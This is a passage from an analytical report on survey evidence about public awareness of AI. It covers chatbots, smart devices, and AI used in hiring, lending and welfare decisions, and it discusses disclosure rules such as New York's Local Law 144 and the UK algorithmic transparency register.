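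Chatbot use alone could account for the rise from 27% to 36%. In February 2026, 16% of adults used a chatbot several times a day or more, while hardly anyone can have done so in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT launched. If recognition of all other AI had not changed, 27% of people would still report frequent interaction without chatbots. Adding frequent chatbot users, if they were spread evenly through the population, would bring the total to 1 − (0.73 × 0.84), or about 39%. These users are probably concentrated among people who already reported a lot of interaction, which would bring the total closer to the 36% Pew found. The trend is therefore compatible with either no improvement in recognition or a modest one.

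Some 51% of adults do not use chatbots, yet only 34% put themselves in the lowest category for interacting with AI. At least 17% of adults must therefore be thinking of something other than chatbots when they say they interact with AI several times a week or more. Search engines are one likely source, since 60% of adults say they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. These summaries are usually labeled, so they are easier to recognize as AI than a spam filter is.

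The dip in February 2024 is harder to explain. By then 23% of adults had used ChatGPT, up from 18% the previous July, so more people should have reported frequent interaction with AI. Perhaps the publicity around ChatGPT narrowed people's idea of AI, and some stopped counting their playlists as AI. The questionnaire may also have caused the dip. Before 2026, Pew's question about how much people had heard of AI opened with a definition that mentioned recognising speech and pictures. Gottfried and colleagues list no result for that question in February 2024, so respondents may not have had the definition in mind when they estimated how often they interacted with AI.

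Wording also complicates the latest figure. In 2026, Pew dropped the definition and added a question about the first type of AI that comes to mind. The published results list this question immediately before the one about interaction. If respondents answered in that order, many had just typed the name of a chatbot when Pew asked how often they interacted with AI. This could have led people who use chatbots to report more interaction and people who don't to report less, and the published figures can't separate the two effects.

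Other figures suggest that use has grown faster than awareness. The share of adults who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025, but had reached only 48% by February 2026. Reported frequent interaction rose by 5 points over those last eight months. *Artificial intelligence*, a summary page from the polling company Ipsos, reports that 24% of Americans said in 2026 that they used AI tools "often", up from 17% the previous autumn. None of these questions tests whether people can recognize AI, so the evidence that reported interaction rose because of more use, rather than better recognition, remains circumstantial. Pew could test this directly by repeating its 2022 quiz alongside the question about interaction.

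### The first thing that comes to mind

An open question, which respondents answer in their own words, shows what people have in mind when a pollster says "AI". In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 29% of Americans named chatbots in general or a particular brand. Another 7% mentioned images and videos, and 6% mentioned other generative AI, so at least 42% thought first of AI that produces text or pictures. Another 8% thought of robots and science fiction.

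Few answers mentioned the uses in Pew's 2022 quiz. Virtual assistants and social media got 2% each and customer service assistants 1%. Driverless cars, which almost everyone has heard of, got less than half a percent. Spam filters, playlists, shopping recommendations, credit scoring, policing and welfare benefits were too rare to have their own categories, although a few mentions may be among the 16% of answers that Pew coded as "other". First associations don't measure knowledge, and someone who answers "ChatGPT" may also know a lot about credit scoring.

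For many people, AI now means a tool they open and type into, which affects how to read their answers to questions about use. They would probably not say that they had "used" or "interacted with" software that ranked their job application, because they did nothing with it. Comparing reported use with actual use can therefore reveal unnoticed AI in products that people choose, but not AI that an organisation applies to them.

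*Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in Australia, Brazil, Canada, France, India, Nigeria, South Korea and the United States. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and Ipsos carried out the survey. Respondents were asked to describe AI and were given no definition. In every country, they often mentioned computers or robots that think for themselves, learn or do human tasks. One Australian could think only of chess programs but supposed that technology companies must be using AI somehow.

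Few of these people had knowingly encountered AI. When Kelley and colleagues asked where they had learned about it, 45% said social media, 42% television reports and 40% films or television shows, while 13% mentioned their own experience with products containing AI. The "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling a technology AI once it becomes familiar, may explain some of this. South Koreans were a partial exception, as they often mentioned assistants and home automation when describing how AI made them feel.

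The two surveys are not directly comparable. Kelley and colleagues asked for a description of AI, while Pew asked for the first type that came to mind, which invites the name of a product. The online panels in Brazil, India and Nigeria were also less representative than Pew's. Still, the answers differ enough to suggest that many people's idea of AI has moved from an imagined machine to a product they can use. Someone who thinks of AI as ChatGPT may well say she used it last week, while someone who used the same apps but thinks of AI as a robot will say she did not. This shift could explain part of the rise in Pew's trend, without anybody having learned more about the software on their phone.

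Some evidence suggests that giving respondents a definition of AI makes little difference to their answers. In a June 2018 pilot with 1,300 Americans, Kelley and colleagues tested their survey with and without a definition and got similar answers to the later questions. The pilot predates ChatGPT, and the main survey focused on attitudes, so the result doesn't settle whether a definition would affect what people say they use.

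### Asking about the device itself

Pollsters can avoid some of these difficulties by asking about one device at a time. In the February 2026 survey, Pew first asked whether people had a thermostat, a doorbell or a vacuum cleaner at home. It then told owners what AI does in some versions of the device and asked whether theirs used AI. Thermostat owners, for example, read that some models learn a household's heating and cooling patterns and adjust the temperature automatically.

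Among owners, 27% said their doorbell used AI, 14% said their vacuum cleaner did and 13% said their thermostat did. Only 2% to 4% were unsure about each device, whereas 14% of people in the Gallup study couldn't say whether they had used any AI-enabled product. Describing a function and naming familiar brands apparently helps people answer, or at least makes them feel confident. Nobody checked the devices, so the answers could be wrong. An owner of a video doorbell may not know whether it recognises a person at the door or merely detects movement. And because the questions mention the use of AI, the answers don't show who would have noticed it unprompted.

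Pew did not apply the method to smart speakers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly 1 in 3 U.S. adults have a smart speaker* (2026) lists the speakers, which 35% of adults have, among "devices that use AI", but Pew asked only whether people had one, without mentioning AI. Pew itself classified the speakers as using AI, as Gallup did with weather apps, though the classification is much less debatable for smart speakers.

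Reporters can easily turn ownership figures like these into claims about awareness. The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, wrote that many of Pew's respondents used products with AI features "without identifying them as AI tools", citing ownership of smartwatches (37%) and smart speakers. Pew had not asked owners of either device whether they thought it used AI, so the 37% could include people who know that their smartwatch does.

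People can also report using AI when they haven't. Google, Microsoft and Meta build AI into services people already had, so someone who uses Google every day may tick "Gemini", the company's AI assistant, because she has seen the name there. *Polling on AI usage (March 2026)* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, asked anyone who selected Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok or Perplexity how they had accessed it. This kind of follow-up question catches some mistaken claims of use. A survey that combined it with Gallup's method, which is designed to catch mistaken denials, could estimate how far the two errors cancel out.

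A narrower question reduces both errors. Epoch AI (2026) told respondents at the start of a monthly survey that "AI service" meant consumer products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. This definition gives a clearer measure of who uses chatbots but leaves out the less visible uses of AI that awareness studies are meant to find.

### Self-assessments across countries

Most international surveys rely on what people say about their own knowledge. Pew Research Center's *AI awareness around the world* (2025) covers 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 47% had heard a little and 14% had heard nothing. India and Kenya were the only countries where less than half the public had heard anything about AI. People who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to have heard a lot.

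Ipsos comes closer to asking about awareness of AI involvement. In its annual AI Monitor survey, it asks people whether they agree with the statement "I know which types of products and services use artificial intelligence". It also asks whether they agree that they have a good understanding of what AI is. Stanford HAI's annual review of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026*, charts the answers to both questions from 2022 to 2025.

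Agreeing with the statement is still much easier than picking the spam filter from a list, and some people agree with almost any statement in a poll. People also can't know how many uses of AI they have missed, so they may be confident only because they are unaware of them. Many of the Gallup respondents who said no despite using a voice assistant might sincerely have agreed that they knew which products use AI.

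In the 2026 AI Monitor, an average of 54% of people across 32 countries said that products and services using AI had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years. This figure is better read as a measure of how much change people attribute to AI than of how much AI has caused. To answer accurately, people would need to know which products use AI and to separate its effects from those of, say, a faster phone. Someone whose lender had begun to screen applications with AI might report no change because she didn't know about it.

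Answers to other international questions depend just as much on what respondents count as AI. In a 21-country survey by Ipsos (2026) for Google, over half of respondents in all but one country said they had used an AI application in the past twelve months. Gallup's American results suggest that, where weather apps and streaming services are common, the share would have been much higher if the survey had listed them.

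Comparisons between countries need particular care. Kelley and colleagues warn that respondents in Indian online panels are especially likely to give answers they think will look good, and that panels in developing countries tend to overrepresent city dwellers. High agreement with "I know which products use AI" could reflect knowledge, a wish to look good or the make-up of the panel. Ipsos could separate these explanations by giving respondents in a few countries a short recognition test with decoys and checking whether those who agree with the statement score any higher.

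## Surveys about hiring, loans, benefits and policing

Shoppers can see the recommendations AI picks for them, even if they don't recognise them as AI, but someone who applies for a loan or a benefit may see only the outcome. The quizzes and checklists described so far mostly leave out such decisions. Evidence on whether people know that AI is used in them comes from surveys that name a use of AI and ask respondents whether they have heard of it. The most detailed are the two waves of the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, from late 2022 and late 2024.

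### Two waves of one British survey

For the first wave, the Ada Lovelace Institute and The Alan Turing Institute surveyed 4,010 adults in Great Britain from a probability panel run by the research company Kantar. The survey covered 17 uses of AI, but each person answered questions about only nine, to keep it to about 20 minutes. For example, people were asked about either welfare benefits or job applications, and about either loans or cancer scans, so about 2,000 people were asked about each of these uses.

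Respondents read a definition of AI and a short description of each technology, then answered yes, no or not sure to the question, "Before today, had you heard of the use of AI technologies for...". About nine in ten had heard of facial recognition for unlocking phones (93%), driverless cars (92%) and robotic vacuum cleaners (89%). Only about a third had heard of AI for assessing job applications (35%), predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan (35%) or using a scan to assess cancer risk (34%). Awareness was lowest for AI that assesses eligibility for welfare benefits, which 19% had heard of and 76% had not.

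In the second wave, all 3,513 respondents were asked about eight uses of AI, and they came from all four UK nations. Six uses were repeated from the first wave, and the two new ones were large language models and mental health chatbots. Including extra people recruited by the Ada Lovelace Institute, the sample had 1,319 people on low incomes (a household income of £1,500 a month or less, adjusted for household size), 962 with low digital skills and 433 Asian people. The Institute invited all 353 Black panel members but fell well short of the 380 Black respondents it had hoped for.

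In 2024, 90% of people had heard of facial recognition in policing and 61% had heard of large language models. Driverless cars were the only other use that more than half the public had heard of. For mental health chatbots, the figure was 25%. The table shows the percentage of people in each wave who had heard of four of the repeated uses.

| Use of AI | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 92 | 93 |
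| Assessing whether a borrower will repay | 35 | 24 |
| Robotic care assistants | 32 | 24 |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 19 | 18 |

The falls in awareness for loans and care assistants are odd, because people rarely forget that something exists, and AI was in the news far more in 2024 than in 2022. The falls are also too big to be chance, since the margin of error for a difference between two samples of this size is about 2.5 points, or somewhat more after weighting.

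Changes in method probably explain more of the falls than any loss of knowledge. The second wave used a different panel, NatCen's, and a different definition of AI. In 2022 respondents read that AI performs tasks "commonly thought to require intelligence". In 2024 respondents read about "human reasoning and logic" and about systems that generate text, images, music or videos. A person who knew that banks score applicants by computer might have counted that as AI in 2022 but not in 2024, after two years of hearing about ChatGPT. The second wave also added Northern Ireland, but its 156 respondents made up only 4% of the sample, too few to account for the falls.

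The Ada Lovelace Institute treats comparisons between the waves as signs of a trend rather than proof. Its conclusion that awareness of risk and eligibility tools has not significantly increased is a safe one. The loan figures also suggest that an awareness score can move by about ten points for reasons largely unrelated to what people know.

Mistaken answers also distort low scores more than high ones. Neither wave included a decoy, such as an invented use of AI. If 10% of those who had never heard of a use said yes anyway, perhaps because the description sounded familiar, actual awareness would be about 9% rather than 18% for welfare benefits, and about 92% rather than 93% for driverless cars.

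### Publicity matters more than being affected

People do not seem to learn about AI mainly by being subject to it. 93% of people had heard of driverless cars, which the Ada Lovelace Institute counts among the technologies that are not yet part of people's everyday experience. Fewer had heard of tools for assessing loans and benefits. The Institute says these tools, and those for assessing cancer scans, are already in use but less visible in public discussion. Facial recognition in policing is also in use, but the Institute describes it as well covered in the media. The share of people who had heard of it was 72 percentage points higher than the share for welfare benefits tools.

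Eight uses are a small basis for a rule, and the Institute based its description of media coverage on judgement rather than a count of articles. Large language models don't help separate the two explanations either, because they were heavily publicised as well as widely used. By late 2024, 40% of people had used one for at least one of the tasks in the survey.

The longer list of uses in the first wave shows that personal contact affects awareness when people can see the technology. Targeted adverts for consumer products were the use that the most people said they had experienced (81%), and 89% of people under 75 had heard of them. Age differences in unlocking a phone with one's face also fit this pattern. Only 23% of people aged 75 or over had experience of it, compared with 67% of younger people, and fewer had heard of it (69% compared with 95%). Many older people still knew of the technology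 without using it, presumably from the news, advertising or their families.

People tend to know about AI that they can see, on television or in their own hands. They rarely see the AI that assesses loans, so somebody could apply for credit every year without learning anything about AI from it. To test this explanation, researchers could take twenty or thirty uses of AI, count the news stories about each, estimate how many people each one affects, and check which number better predicts awareness.

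### Whether claimants are more likely to know

People on low incomes have more reason than most to know how officials assess benefit claims. The second wave included 1,319 low-income respondents, enough to detect a difference in awareness of about 3 percentage points between them and the roughly 2,200 other respondents. The Ada Lovelace Institute broke down perceived benefits and concerns by income, digital skills and ethnicity, but it reported awareness only for the public as a whole. It has released the full dataset, so other researchers could compare awareness by income without a new survey.

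The income gap on Pew's quiz suggests that benefit claimants are less aware of the technology than other people, though they could be more aware if they hear about it from advice workers or one another. Income is only a rough guide to who claims, since some claimants have jobs and some poor people claim nothing. A future wave could ask people whether they have claimed a benefit in the past few years.

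The groups do differ in their attitudes. Among Black respondents, 71% were concerned about AI in welfare assessment, compared with 59% of the public. The Institute calculated a net benefit score for each use by subtracting how concerned a person was from how beneficial they thought it was. People on low incomes had lower scores for most uses, even after the Institute adjusted for age, sex, education, digital skills, ethnicity and whether they had heard of the use. Because the adjustment included awareness, differences in awareness probably don't explain the gap.

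In 2024, people who had heard of a use of AI were more likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns. This held for every use surveyed, including welfare and loan assessment, except police facial recognition and large language models. As with the lower worry among high scorers on Pew's quiz, this doesn't show that learning about AI makes people approve of it. In the first wave, however, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that people who had heard of targeted advertising were more likely than others to find it more concerning than beneficial. Most people have a lot of experience with those adverts, but few can have watched an AI tool assess a benefit claim.

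### Opinions about something new

Between the two waves, the share of people who were concerned about AI in welfare assessment rose from 44% to 59%, but the share who had heard of it did not rise. In 2024, 18% had heard of this use, so at least 41% of the public, or about seven in ten of those concerned, were concerned about it without having knowingly heard of it before the survey.

When the Ada Lovelace Institute asked what benefits AI might bring to welfare assessment, only 12% of respondents said they didn't know. The figure was 17% for large language models, which far more people had heard of. People seem to have based their answers about welfare on what they already thought about computers, officials and claimants.

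The descriptions also gave respondents something to react to. In 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute told respondents that AI learns from data about earlier applicants, such as their employment history and disability status, and that many applications are considered only after the computer has marked them as eligible. Someone who had never heard of the practice could reasonably find that worrying. A description in which the tool only moved the simplest claims to the front of the queue might well have worried fewer people.

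People who know little about a use of AI judge it partly by their politics. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the chapter on British social attitudes, people with authoritarian views are more positive about AI in welfare assessment and facial recognition in policing than people with libertarian views. The political divide appears for both uses, even though nearly everyone has heard of facial recognition in policing and hardly anyone has heard of AI in welfare assessment. Opinions of the welfare tool may mostly reflect opinions of welfare itself.

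People's answers also depend on the format of the question. In the 2024 Ada Lovelace survey, people on the whole thought the benefits of AI in loan assessment outweighed the concerns. But when DSIT asked people to choose between pairs of applications in an earlier wave of its tracker survey, they were averse to using AI to assess the risk of someone not repaying a loan. They were particularly positive about using it to identify people in need of financial support, though both tasks might draw on much the same bank records. Someone can find AI acceptable for loans when rating it alone and still reject it when the alternative is a kinder use.

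These opinions have some value as forecasts of how people would react if they learned that benefits offices use such tools, but they are poor evidence about what people have noticed. People can object to a practice once someone describes it, even if they had never heard of it, and the objections were sensible. In the second wave, 60% worried that AI would be less able than a welfare officer to take account of individual circumstances, and 60% worried that officials would rely on it too heavily.

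Awareness of AI in the welfare system stayed flat, so the rise in concern from 44% to 59% can't have come from many more people discovering it. Concern rose for all six uses covered in both surveys, so some of the increase probably reflects a general change of mood about AI after ChatGPT. Privacy worries were part of the rise, as the share of people worried about the security of their personal information in welfare assessment went from 19% to 33%. The change of panel may also have contributed. Researchers would have to rule out a general change of mood before treating rising concern as a sign that people are noticing a loss of influence.

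### Hiring and housing

In 2022, 35% of British adults had heard of AI being used to assess job applications, including some who knew of it from recruiting staff. The survey also asked how much personal experience people had with each technology, but the Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that it can't tell whether those who reported experience with job screening had used it to recruit or had applied for a job. Recruiters are far more likely than applicants to know what the software does.

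On balance, concern about AI outweighed its perceived benefit for job screening, while the reverse was true for loan assessment, even though equal shares of the public had heard of the two uses. In recruitment, 49% thought AI would make the process faster and easier, but only 13% thought it would judge suitability more accurately than recruiters, and 64% worried that employers would rely on it too heavily.

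The Institute dropped the question on job screening from the second wave. It wanted every respondent to answer about every use, so that each group would be large enough to analyse, and this left room for fewer uses. It did ask about applicants' own use of AI, and found that 11% of people had used a large language model to help them apply for a job and 39% would not want to. The more recent data therefore don't show how many people know that employers may use AI to screen them. The 35% figure predates the wide use of chatbots by applicants, and this survey doesn't show whether it has since risen.

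There is even less evidence on housing. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a 2022 study by Britain Thinks and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, which combined a survey with other methods. People knew a lot about recommendation systems and the kinds of robots they had seen in the media, but little about AI in what the study called "wider societal systems", such as deciding who gets priority for social housing. This matches the result for welfare benefits, where decisions also matter a great deal to a fairly small part of the population.

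### Naming a use in government

Other pollsters have asked about government use of AI in general instead of one use at a time. Appian's *Is UK Public Sector Maximising the Impact of AI?* (2026) reports that 75% of 1,000 UK adults could not name a single way the public sector uses AI. Appian, a software company that sells to governments, commissioned the survey from the polling firm Censuswide, according to Interface's *75% of UK citizens cannot name a single way the government uses* (2026).

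The finding that 75% of people could not name a public-sector use of AI does not contradict the survey from little more than a year earlier, in which 90% had heard of facial recognition in policing. Naming a use from memory is much harder than recognising one that a pollster describes. Some people may also think of "the public sector" as offices and hospitals and forget the police. If the two samples were comparable, at least 65% of adults would have recognised police facial recognition but been unable to name it, or any other public-sector use, from memory.

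Appian's explanation for why people can't name a use is doubtful. It suggests that nearly half of government AI projects are invisible to citizens because the projects are standalone tools or additions to existing systems. It recommends building AI into the core processes of public services, which may improve efficiency and is also what the company sells. But assessing benefit claims is a core process, and it was the least known of the eight uses in the Ada Lovelace survey. AI inside a core process may be harder to notice than a chatbot on a council's website.

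Most other findings on AI in government concern trust. In Appian's poll, 39% of people trusted central government to use AI responsibly. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that 40% of more than 2,000 UK adults trusted the public sector to do so. Opinium carried out that poll for the innovation charity Nesta, which makes it a useful check on Appian's figure. It also found that 41% thought AI was dangerous and that the public sector shouldn't use it. People may hold that view without being able to name anything they would want the government to stop doing.

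Hale (2026), in *Citizens want the benefits of AI, but they also want to know*, covers another report on public services, which found that people want to know more about how governments use AI. This finding also measures preference rather than awareness, though people who can't name any uses might understandably want to be told about some.

The word "AI" itself affects the answers. In its 2025 to 2026 survey, DSIT found that 77% of adults were comfortable with how government used the data it collected to make better decisions and deliver services, almost twice the share who trusted central government with AI in Appian's poll. The comparison is imperfect because one survey measured comfort and the other trust, and their samples differed. But an official could describe the same benefits tool as "using data to make better decisions" or as "AI", and respondents who don't know the tool can judge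 it only by the description.

Human oversight makes a similar difference. When Appian asked about AI making decisions without human oversight, only 40% of people were comfortable with it selecting cases for tax or benefits checks, and the same share were comfortable with it analysing NHS scans. The Ada Lovelace survey asked about AI in cancer scans without ruling out a doctor's involvement, and 86% thought it would be beneficial.

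### "Have you heard of it?" and "Was it used on you?"

The New Statesman's *The AI gap in government* (2026) describes Appian's 75% as people who seem unable to name an AI application "they've encountered in the public sector". This changes the finding, because someone may be able to name police facial recognition without having encountered it, or may have encountered an AI tool in a tax office without being able to name it. The mistake is easy to make, and the Ada Lovelace Institute describes its own awareness question as asking whether people had "previously encountered" each application, then reports the answers as the share who had heard of it.

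The first wave asked about personal experience. About 12% of people reported at least some experience of facial recognition in policing, 11% of AI in welfare assessment and 8% of AI that assesses cancer risk from a scan. These answers are weak evidence of actual exposure, because most of these people probably could not have known whether AI was used. Someone walking past a police camera can't tell whether software is comparing faces, and a patient may be just as unsure about a scan.

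The 11% who reported experience with AI tools for welfare looks especially doubtful because only 19% had heard of such tools. If everyone who reported experience had already heard of them, more than half of that 19% must have worked with the tools or believed that AI had assessed one of their claims. More likely, some respondents read in the questionnaire that benefits offices sometimes use AI, remembered making a claim and inferred that AI had assessed it. They may have been right, but their inference relied partly on information from the questionnaire.

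Some people can't tell whether AI was involved even when they have seen the content themselves. In the second wave of its survey, the Ada Lovelace Institute asked about online harms that AI may have produced, including false information, financial fraud and deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos). For every harm, at least 20% of people were unsure whether what they had seen came from AI. The report still describes the results as "high exposure to AI-generated harms", with 58% having experienced fraud and 61% false information. People can be fairly sure that someone tried to defraud them without knowing whether the fraudster used AI to write the message.

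People have fewer clues that AI was involved in a refused loan than in a deepfake, so a better study would start from an organisation's records. A bank could draw a random sample of recent applicants, some assessed with an AI tool and some without, and have an independent pollster ask them whether AI was involved. Comparing their answers with the records would show how often applicants correctly identified AI use and how often they reported it when there was none, which a general survey can't measure.

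## Whether people could have known: notices and public registers

Someone who doesn't know that AI assessed her application may have overlooked a notice or never received one. She would give a pollster the same answer either way. Records of what organisations disclose can help show which happened. But a pollster can't mark an answer about a particular decision right or wrong without knowing whether the organisation used AI, which is often uncertain.

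### How much organisations use AI

*Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues of a New York City law on automated hiring tools, reports that no reliable source gives the share of employers that use such tools. Existing surveys suggest that AI in recruitment is widespread and growing. But it can do anything from scheduling interviews to ranking candidates, so even a perfect count of the employers that use it wouldn't show how many let it affect who gets the job.

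It is also unclear how many lenders use AI. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance, *Circular 2023-03* (2023), refers to "some creditors" that use complex algorithms involving AI, which could mean a handful of lenders or most of them. Lenders have scored applicants by formula for decades, and whether a simple scorecard counts as AI depends on the definition.

Governments publish more, but their lists count tools rather than the people affected. Vota (2026), in the blog post *USA*, reports more than 1,700 uses of AI in the US federal government's 2024 inventory, including 227 that agencies flagged as affecting people's rights or safety. New York City also publishes a yearly list of its algorithmic tools, and the 2026 edition was the longest so far. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city relies on its agencies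 to declare what they use, so the list could have grown because agencies used more tools or because they disclosed more of them.

One British tool is better documented than most. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes, can ask for an advance to cover their costs until the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine learning model to estimate how likely a request is to be fraudulent. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the tool's entry in a public register, states that the department paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, but the department withholds how often it uses the model. If the model scored every request, it made at least 1.4 million assessments that year. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, estimates about one million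 people in a year. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had already complained that DWP had not told the public how many of these claims an algorithm reviewed, according to PublicTechnology's *Parliament pushes DWP for info on impact of AI on benefit claims*.

In July 2025 the government told Parliament that the model used to score requests for advances was DWP's only machine learning model in live use at scale (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*). A pollster could therefore assume that somebody who asked for an advance that year probably got a score. That assumption would be much riskier for somebody who had made an ordinary benefit claim, applied for a job or asked a bank for a loan.

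### New York's notices to job applicants

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the most closely studied law requiring people to be told about AI. Employers that use an automated tool to screen applicants must have it independently audited each year for bias by race and sex, publish the results on their websites and notify applicants. They can give this notice with the job advertisement or by email or post. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but employers don't have to provide one unless another law requires it, for example because of a disability.

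The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers using the same software could therefore have different duties, depending on how much their recruiters defer to it. An applicant who receives no notice can't tell whether the employer uses no tool, uses one that the law doesn't cover, or has broken the law.

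About five months after the law took effect, 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers for the audits and notices. They found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count of only 19 audits linked to the law in its first six months, so the students probably missed few that others could find.

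Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer had anything to disclose. They do not conclude that the other employers broke the law. Some may have had no tool, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, kept an audit private to avoid lawsuits, or notified applicants by email. The table shows how much the result depends on the share of employers that used a covered tool, which is unknown. It assumes that every employer that posted a notice used one.

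| Employers assumed to use a covered tool | Number out of 391 | Share of them with a notice on their website |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 | 33% |
| 20% | 78 | 17% |
| 40% | 156 | 8% |
| 60% | 235 | 6% |

Most of these employers that used covered tools posted no notice that the students could find, unless very few used such tools at all. The count leaves out notices sent by email or post, which only real applicants would have received.

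DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account, reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the published bias audits of 32 companies and identified one breach. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential breaches. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints.

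The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, but an applicant will rarely complain about a missing notice unless she already suspects that the employer used a tool, which the notice was supposed to tell her. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published their study. That is poor evidence that employers were complying, because applicants who should have received a notice but didn't were the least likely to know that they had reason to complain.

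The Comptroller's comparison covers published audits, so it doesn't show how many applicants received a notice. DLA Piper advises employers to keep records of their notices. With access to those records, researchers could compare what applicants remember with what employers sent them. Similar research may soon be possible in Illinois, which has required employers to give notices about AI since January 2026 (National Law Review, 2026).

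### Credit refusals and the delayed European duty

US lenders must explain a refusal in an adverse-action notice. Under the CFPB guidance, the reasons must be specific and must be the main ones, and ticking a box on a sample form is not enough if the listed reasons don't fit. The lender does not have to mention AI. The mortgage applicant imagined at the start might read that she had not been in her job long enough, but a machine learning model, an old-fashioned scorecard or a bank employee could each have refused her for that reason. If a pollster then asked her whether the bank had used AI, her best answer would be "not sure".

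Notices that give the reasons for a credit decision can help an applicant contest it without making her any more aware of AI. Lenders send them after unfavourable decisions, so applicants whom the same model approves may hear nothing about how the bank decided. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew an earlier circular on refusals based on complex algorithms, as its *Withdrawn Guidance* records, but lenders must still give reasons because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires it.

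The EU's AI Act will require organisations to tell people when they use certain high-risk AI systems to make, or help make, decisions about them. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that summer postponed it. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

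According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, the delay doesn't cover the separate transparency duties for AI systems that interact directly with people, such as chatbots. Under this law, Europeans will therefore gain the right to know that they are talking to a chatbot well before the right to know that AI helped refuse them a loan. People already recognise chatbots far more readily than loan assessment tools, and the new timetable could widen that gap.

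The postponement gives researchers time to run a survey before the duty begins. They could ask recent applicants for jobs and loans whether AI was used in the decisions, then repeat the questions in 2028. If awareness rose much more among applicants than among other people, the notices would be a likely cause. If it rose equally in both groups, news coverage would be a more likely explanation.

### Britain's register of government tools

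The UK government publishes descriptions of its algorithmic tools instead of notifying each person affected. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), launched in November 2021, public bodies fill in a template on how and why they use a tool, and the government puts the records online. Central government departments and many of their attached public bodies must now publish these records, with exemptions for sensitive information. Local councils are not required to, although they decide matters such as who gets priority for social housing.

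The register was almost empty for its first few years. Officials added 53 of its 59 records in the year to May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), so it held about six in May 2024. The total had reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. A later unofficial count, Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, found 136 records from 73 bodies, including six from the Department for Work and Pensions.

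The register now covers AI in the benefits system, as one of DWP's records describes the Universal Credit Advances model. That record appeared on 16 December 2025, about a year after the Ada Lovelace Institute had asked people about AI for assessing benefit eligibility. In April 2025 a minister had said that DWP was still finalising its records, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025). That September the Information Commissioner ruled on a request for details of the AI tools that DWP meant to publish, and decided that the department could not withhold them on the ground that it would publish them later (ICO, *Department for Work and Pensions (DWP)*, 2025).

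The tool on the register also differs from the one in that survey. The registered tool estimates the risk of fraud in a request for an advance, and DWP states that decisions about entitlement to the benefit are separate. An eligibility score could also qualify for the register, and the UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* gives one as an example. A claimant who had read the entry on advances might reasonably tell a pollster that she had heard of AI for detecting benefit fraud but not for assessing eligibility.

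A claimant also can't learn from the register whether the model flagged her own request. DWP sends high-risk requests to its staff for review, mixed with a random selection of others for comparison. Staff don't see a risk score or know whether a request was flagged or randomly selected. This guards against bias, because an official who knew that the model had flagged a claimant might look harder for reasons to refuse her. But it also means that the official who decides her case couldn't tell her if she asked. She would learn little from the wait either, since requests that the model flags and staff approve typically take only a day longer than those approved automatically.

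In July 2025 an MP asked whether DWP tells claimants when algorithmic tools assess their claims. The minister referred him to the department's Personal Information Charter, a general document on how it handles data, and added that DWP does not use AI to replace human judgement in refusing a payment (Parallel Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2025). A claimant who seeks out the charter can learn that the department uses AI, but not what happened to her own claim.

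For *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, Australia's information regulator, the OAIC, searched the websites of 23 agencies in October 2025 to see whether they disclosed their use of automated decisions. The term covers everything from simple calculators to machine learning. All 23 agencies had legal authority to automate decisions, but only four disclosed that they did so. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and ten did not mention them. None had published a policy on when and how it automates decisions.

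The OAIC did not ask the agencies what they used, so the 19 others may have had nothing to disclose. The New York study has the same gap. The OAIC's report counts two of the 19 as likely users based on outside evidence, although its appendix marks three. The review shows that a member of the public who ran some simple searches would usually not have found an answer, and most people never run such searches.

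### What low awareness can mean

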